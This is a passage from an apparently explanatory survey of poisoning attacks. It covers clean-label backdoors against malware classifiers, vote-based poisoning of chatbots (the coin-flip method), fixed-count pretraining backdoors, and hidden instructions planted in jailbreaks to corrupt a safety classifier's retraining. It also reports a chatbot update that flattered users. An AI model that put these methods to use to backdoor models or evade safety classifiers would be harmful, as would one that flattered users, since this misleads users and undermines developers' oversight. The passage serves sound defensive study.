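2. He alters harmless programs so that they have these values but still work as before.
3. He submits them to the scanning service, where the antivirus programs correctly find them harmless.
4. A security company trains its classifier on the files, and the classifier comes to treat the trigger as a sign of safety.
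5. The attacker gives his malware the same values and releases it.

In NIST's terms, this is clean-label backdoor poisoning. It resembles the "spam foretold" attack, except that the attacker can use the trigger in any malware they write later.

The main experiment used EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 features, such as file size, that can be extracted without running the file. Severi and colleagues chose the trigger with SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's verdict on a file. One strategy gives the most influential features values that are rare or only weakly associated with either class. Rare values work for the same reason that rare header tokens did against SpamBayes. A second, stealthier strategy builds up a combination of values that many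 harmless files already share.

The researchers added a trigger to malware that an unpoisoned classifier based on decision trees had recognised. In the most effective attack, a trigger of eight features and 6,000 poisoned files, or 1 per cent of the training set, made the poisoned classifier miss more than 97 per cent of this malware. Even when only 0.25 per cent of the training set was poisoned, it missed more than half. A neural network was harder to mislead and required a larger trigger, but with a trigger of 32 features it missed about 95 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed in either case, so a company that tested its new classifier on such files would not have noticed the attack.

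These attacks assume that the attacker can set any feature he likes. In a real program, many features depend on one another, and changing some of them would break the file. The researchers found 17 that their tool could change in arbitrary Windows programs. With a trigger limited to these, the attack on the decision-tree classifier was weaker, though still serious:

| How the attacker chose the trigger's values | Triggered malware recognised after the attack | Recognised after the best of three defences | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Harmless files removed |
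|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 59% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Values that say little about either class | 56% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| A combination common among harmless files | 83% | 84% | 1,607 | 115,282 |

Isolation Forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest, was the best defence in the first two rows. It removed every poisoned file, but only when the researchers applied it to the 32 most important features. When they applied it to all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files. Against the stealthier trigger it removed 204 poisoned files. A clustering method did slightly better there, but it also discarded over a third of the harmless training files. The attacker therefore has to choose between a strong attack that a prepared defender can undo and a weaker one that is very hard to remove.

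The recovery to 99 per cent also shows that the poisoned files caused the lower figures in the first two rows. If the trigger itself had disguised the malware, removing those files would not have helped.

Severi and colleagues then checked the labels by altering 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and running them in a closed test environment. Some were unsuitable, mostly because they were already larger than the trigger's file size. All the harmless programs given the trigger kept their harmless label, and two commercial antivirus programs also classed them as harmless. Only 61 to 66 per cent of the altered malware still worked, though an attacker who writes his own malware could presumably design it to work with the trigger.

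The attack also worked on other file types. With 1.5 per cent of its training data poisoned, a classifier for PDF documents recognised on average 21 per cent of the malware carrying the trigger, though it was trained on only 10,000 files. A classifier for Android apps recognised 43 per cent when 2 per cent of its training data was poisoned.

The attack may be harder than it appears from these percentages because of the number of files it requires. Severi and colleagues write that commercial classifiers need tens to hundreds of millions of training files. To alter one per cent of 50 million, an attacker would have to submit half a million programs, and a scanning service might well notice so many with the same peculiarity. The attack is more practical against a company that updates an existing classifier on a small batch of recent files.

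### What newer studies add

The original attack works less well on newer data. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated it on EMBER and on a 2024 successor, with 1 per cent poison both times. On the newer data, the strongest of the original triggers got only about 15 per cent of malware past the classifier when the attacker altered harmless files chosen at random. When the attacker instead chose harmless files that resembled malware, an idea other researchers had published in 2025, the same triggers succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

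This is probably because an obviously harmless file has other features that already predict its label, so the classifier learns little from the trigger. If a file looks like malware but is labelled harmless, the trigger may be the best predictor of that label.

| Trigger values, on the 2024 data | Success with random harmless files | Success with malware-like harmless files | Malware-like poison caught by Isolation Forest |
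|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| A combination common among harmless files | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| Values that say little about either class and often occur together | 11% | 99% | 10% |

The last row shows a new kind of trigger that is both strong and hard to find, so the attacker largely avoids having to choose between the two. But Utomo and colleagues altered only the lists of feature values and did not build working programs that had those values, so some of these triggers may be harder to use in practice.

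Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, worked with program files and made harmless programs resemble malware instead of searching for ones that already did. Their attacker repeatedly queries the current detector for its score while changing up to 20,000 bytes that do not affect what the program does, until the detector classifies the program as malicious. The attacker then adds a 96-byte trigger to the file's header.

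The targets were two already trained neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. The researchers updated them on 32,000 further files, so 1 per cent poison meant only 320 files. In one network, 5 per cent of triggered malware passed when the poisoned files contained only the trigger, and the attack raised this share to between 65 and 73 per cent. In the other, the share rose only from 10 to 14 per cent, but it exceeded 99 per cent with a trigger from an earlier attack. Three defences designed for backdoors gave little protection. One stopped the attack on the second network, but only by reducing the network's accuracy to chance.

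This attack requires a file that resembles malware to the learning detector but that the antivirus programs used for labelling classify as harmless. Xin and colleagues submitted two types of poisoned program to VirusTotal, 100 of each, and only one of each type reached the usual threshold of being flagged as malicious by at least five antivirus programs. When the attacker instead started from fragments of real malware, 97 per cent of the programs reached the threshold and the attack failed.

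Some reported success has little to do with poisoning. When Yang and colleagues tested malware classifiers with drift detectors, the largest trigger for Windows programs got all malware past a classifier trained without any poisoned files. With the smallest trigger, the success rate rose from 78 per cent without poisoning to about 86 per cent with 1,000 poisoned files.

Adding more poisoned files could even hurt the attacker there. One type of drift detector uses an autoencoder, like the water treatment plant's detector, and has to keep files distinct enough to reconstruct them. When too many poisoned files crowded the region where it placed typical harmless files, it moved files with the trigger elsewhere. Malware with the trigger then looked unusual, so a human analyst was more likely to examine it.

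All these studies retrain the classifier once after the poisoning, so they do not show how long a trigger lasts once analysts find malware that carries it and add this malware to the training set with the correct label. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested a related attack over many rounds. It followed detectors of Android malware through three years of monthly retraining, in which each detector received labels for the 400 new apps it classified with the least certainty. The attacker grafted pieces of harmless apps onto all his malware, and the altered apps replaced the originals in retraining. As in the red herring attack, the misleading features therefore entered training in correctly labelled malware.

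Herzog and colleagues propose a detector called MalSets, in which adding features to an app can never lower its malware score. None of the altered malware evaded MalSets in the 30 months they evaluated, and under attack it balanced missed threats and false alarms better than any other detector they tested. They did not poison the harmless class, but if an attacker did so with a trigger made only of added features, MalSets could not treat that trigger as a sign of safety, however many harmless training files contained it. Harmless files that resemble malware might still do damage by teaching the detector that some features of malware are harmless.

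### Why correct labels are not enough

Both attacks make the learner rely on features that have no bearing on whether an input does harm, but they add those features to opposite classes. The worm's author adds them to malicious samples, so the learner classifies traffic without them as safe. The malware author puts them in harmless samples, which leads the learner to classify any file that contains them as safe.

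Having an expert check the labels would not help, because they are all correct. In the toy example, the signature "A and B" fits the captured worms as well as "A, B, X and Y" does. The training data is not enough to determine which rule is right, so the outcome depends on which one the learning algorithm selects, and the attacker can choose his samples with that in mind. Still, a correct rule fits all the data, and a learner with the right additional knowledge could find it. In the construction by Kearns and Li, by contrast, wrongly labelled examples make two different situations look identical to every learner.

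For worms, Newsome and colleagues suggest getting that knowledge by watching a vulnerable server while the worm takes it over. This shows which bytes the exploit uses, so a system that builds its signature from them will ignore X and Y. The monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software, which is more work than collecting traffic at a network gateway. A malware classifier could similarly judge files by what they do when they run, since a trigger in the file header does not change that. Companies use classifiers that do not run the file because these are fast and can block the file before it does anything.

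Correct labels are also harder to get than these attacks assume. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that antivirus programs often look for short byte patterns. Overwriting a few bytes of a malicious file can make an antivirus program label it harmless while barely changing the input to a learning classifier. Training on slightly varied copies with that false label then makes the classifier judge the original safe. The reverse change gets a harmless program blocked. In a simulation with 13 antivirus programs and eight classifiers, poisoned samples equal to 0.06 per cent of the training data per target made the classifiers misjudge 92 per cent of the chosen files. On VirusTotal itself, the researchers could push harmless files past the usual thresholds for malware, but for malicious files they report only a large drop in the number of detections.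 An attacker who wants malware to pass may therefore find it easier to submit correctly labelled files with a trigger than to obtain false labels.

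## Language models trained on users' votes

The malware author in the previous section relied on antivirus programs to label his files. A chatbot user can often supply the label himself by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. If the developer trains a shared model on these votes, one user's votes may change what other people read. The "not spam" button at a webmail provider works in much the same way, except that the shared system sorts text instead of writing it.

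### How votes change a model

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own. The company rates these with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. This is called preference training when the ratings reflect which answers people like.

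Most answers receive no vote, so a developer may train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict whether a user would mark an answer with a heart. Users did so for about 0.1 per cent of messages, but the researchers raised the share to 10 per cent in their training set of a million examples. In a live test, the chatbot trained with the most weight on predicted hearts received 28 per cent more hearts. Too much weight on hearts also taught the chatbot to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

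Ordinary users give hearts so rarely that someone who gives 1,000 contributes as many as they do over about a million messages. A spammer who moves his own mail out of junk folders has the same advantage.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that, among other changes, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an additional reward signal. The new model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behavior.

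The case shows how a bad update can pass a developer's checks, although nobody had attacked the model. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up votes, so they can have the same bias as the training signal. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A false claim about one obscure subject would be harder to notice than a change of tone in every conversation.

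### Voting for a dictated answer

Users can vote only on what the model writes, which seems to prevent them from teaching it anything new. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way round this for an attacker who can do nothing but write prompts and vote:

1. He gives the model a false statement and an ordinary one, and tells it to flip a coin and repeat one of them. He may add a question that other users might ask.
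2. If the model repeats the false statement, he votes it up. If it repeats the other, he can vote that down.
3. The developer adds the prompt, the answer and the vote to the training data and updates the model.
4. Another user asks the question without mentioning a coin, and the updated model is more likely to give the false answer.

The coin flip matters because of how the model learns from votes. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that trains on individual votes without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, an answer y and a vote f, which is 1 or −1, it minimises

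1 − σ(f · β · (r − z)), with r = ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀ is the probability that the model gave the answer before the update, and π is the probability afterwards. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, β sets the strength of the effect, and z measures how far the model has moved overall from its earlier version. For an upvoted answer, training therefore adjusts the model to increase r.

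If the attacker ordered the model to repeat the false statement, π₀ might be 0.99, and r could rise to at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. With a coin flip, π₀ is about 0.5 and r can rise to 0.69, so the model can learn much more from the vote. A prompt that made the false statement very unlikely would let r rise further, but the attacker would rarely get to vote for the statement.

The researchers attacked Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and simulated honest users with a public collection of rated answers. They tried to plant facts about invented creatures, false financial news, and a habit of writing code that skips a security check when it connects to a cryptocurrency exchange. They then measured how often the model preferred the planted answer in multiple-choice questions:

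| What the attacker planted | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Planted answer preferred without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented creatures, coin flip only | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented creatures, coin flip and question | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

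An attacker who could write the training examples himself reached 97 per cent for the invented creatures. The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

A model guessing at random between two options would prefer the planted one half the time, so the 51 per cent in the first row means that the model had stopped favouring the ordinary answer, not that it strongly favoured the false one. It is also easier to make a model prefer a statement than produce it unprompted, and the multiple-choice questions tested only preference. The code attack took 2,000 poisoned examples, two fifths of the training set, though the paper refers to a few hundred.

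Ordinary votes gave some protection. The poison raised the model's preference for false news by 58 percentage points with 2,000 ordinary votes and by 41 points with 10,000. But those votes concerned other subjects, and the model had already trained on the same collection. Real users who asked about a company in the news might vote a false story down. Few people would ask about an invented creature, so probably nobody would correct what the attacker had taught the model about it.

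### What developers do with votes

The experiment differed greatly from a commercial system. It used a few thousand examples, every poisoned vote entered the training set, and votes were the only training signal. An attacker would need 100,000 votes to supply 10 per cent of Meta's million examples. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers may already filter out such attacks.

Published accounts suggest that practice varies. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but did not heavily filter the data on hearts and kept adversarial examples in it. They had tried removing votes that would teach the model not to refuse harmful requests, but this brought little benefit. They relied instead on separate rewards for safety and helpfulness, both based on trained annotators' judgements. The safety reward should counteract votes for dangerous answers,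 but a plausible false story about a company may not look unsafe.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system at Meta. It produced 15 versions of a social chat model, retraining on live conversations after the public launch. The main reward came from trained annotators, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. In the end the developers used only two of these signals to help select training examples: predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

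Before annotation, the developers filtered conversations for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicate prompts and allowed no single chatbot character to supply more than 3 per cent of the data. These steps were meant to improve quality and variety, but removing near-duplicates would also hinder an attacker who sent almost the same coin-flip prompt hundreds of times. The 3 per cent limit would help less, since it lets one character supply 30,000 conversations in a set of a million.

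Researchers also clean feedback to correct for the habits of honest users. *WildReward* (2026), which infers users' satisfaction from what they write next, treats complaints about correct refusals as noise and discards reactions with no clear meaning. An attacker's vote would probably pass this filter, because it is clear and positive. A more specific defence would ignore votes on answers that repeat text from the user's prompt. This would stop the simplest coin-flip attack, but an attacker could evade it by asking the model to rephrase the statement.

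Developers can avoid using votes where a program can check the answer, as with many mathematical problems. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no preference labels to poison. Automatic checking does not help with qualities that only people can judge, such as whether a conversation is pleasant.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

A cap on the attacker's share of the data, like the ones recommended to webmail providers, protects a model only if the damage depends on that share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the damage may depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents. Their study, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined pretraining on public web text rather than retraining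 on live use, so the attacker publishes documents instead of voting.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, repeating each run three times for a total of 72 models.

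Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although those 250 made up only 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

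A defence that caps the attacker's share of the training data becomes weaker as the training set grows. A limit of 0.1 per cent allows 100 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, but 10,000 in a set of 10 million. If 250 are enough for an attack on either set, the limit protects only the smaller one.

SpamBayes showed a similar effect for rare tokens, because the attacker had to outweigh only the few messages that already contained the token, however large the inbox was. A trigger phrase that appears only in the poisoned data is probably even easier to exploit, because the clean text, however much of it there is, contains no examples to outweigh. The limit Kearns and Li proved does not rule this out, since a trigger that ordinary users never type barely affects the average error.

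Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further and is closer to retraining on users' votes. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

Later work shows limits to this rule. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 100,000 clean examples learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 poisoned examples, but not from 400. In another test, more clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples, but 1,500 still worked among 400,000 clean ones, at less than 0.4 per cent of the set. Adding clean data can therefore stop an attacker who has barely enough poisoned examples, but it may do little against one who has a few times as many.

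More complicated behaviour may also require more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested triggers meant to make a model misbehave when it acts as an agent. When poison made up 0.01 per cent or less of the pretraining data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts after post-training. At 0.1 per cent, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on a fifth of prompts. That backdoor hardly worked straight after pretraining and became effective only in the later stages of training.

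Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, not the number of documents needed. A chatbot that trains on votes makes this easier, since anyone with an account can submit examples. But the developer can trace those examples to the account, which is rarely possible with a web page.

### What "integrity" means for generated text

A vote attack is causative because it works through training, and it can be targeted, for instance at the model's answers about one company. The distinction between integrity and availability is harder to apply because Barreno and colleagues based it on false negatives and false positives, which exist only if each input has a correct class. A chatbot writes an answer instead of choosing a class, and a bad answer may be false, dangerous, insecure or merely flattering.

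The term "integrity attack" can reasonably be extended to attacks that make a chatbot give other people answers that violate the developer's standards, while the service otherwise works normally. Planted news and insecure code fit this definition. An availability attack would make the model useless, for example by causing it to produce gibberish or refuse harmless requests. The pretraining experiment was an availability attack by this definition, so the evidence that a fixed number of examples is enough for an integrity attack comes from the fine-tuning tests.

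A reward model can still make a false negative as originally defined, by predicting approval for a harmful answer that it should have rejected. Hilel and colleagues used KTO, which has no reward model, so this error could not occur in their experiment.

The extended definition also leaves the developer to decide what counts as harm. With spam, the recipient usually decides. Users' opinions cannot settle the question as easily for a chatbot, because many users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT and because the attacker manipulates the votes.

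### Safety classifiers that retrain on jailbreaks

Many developers use a second language model to check what users send to a chatbot. This safety classifier looks for harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the chatbot's refusals. Like a spam filter, it classifies each message, so a missed jailbreak is a false negative and a blocked harmless question is a false positive. Developers have to keep retraining it because people invent new jailbreaks.

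Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, attacked a retraining method called Rapid Response, which Anthropic uses in its safeguards. When the developer discovers a new jailbreak that got past the classifier, another language model writes variations of it, and the classifier trains on these as unsafe examples. The variations let the classifier learn from a few cases, but they also multiply whatever an attacker manages to submit.

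The attacker hides instructions in his jailbreaks so that the model writing the variations produces examples he has chosen. For the integrity attack, these are harmless texts from which he has removed a particular subject. The subject then appears only in safe examples, so the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of safety. The attacker can later get a harmful request accepted by mentioning the subject. As in the red herring attack on worm detectors, he influences only the malicious class, but here the planted examples are mislabeled because the system marks everything derived from a jailbreak as unsafe.

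The researchers simulated this with Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier, and a training set of 6,000 examples. Poisoning 1 per cent of the set took 18 submissions. The classifier then missed up to 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the chosen subject. In the availability version of the attack, it blocked up to 100 per cent of harmless requests of a chosen kind. The integrity attack also worked when the researchers put the examples directly into the training set, so dropping the step that writes variations would not be enough to protect a developer.

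Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model screened submissions. It caught about 90 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. Screening is difficult here because every genuine submission is also an attack. In the second, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions wrote the variations. In a test where the attacker wanted the classifier to block questions about law, this reduced the share of those questions blocked from 98 per cent to zero. The attacker did not adapt the instructions to the defence, and the researchers expect that an attacker who did would be more successful.
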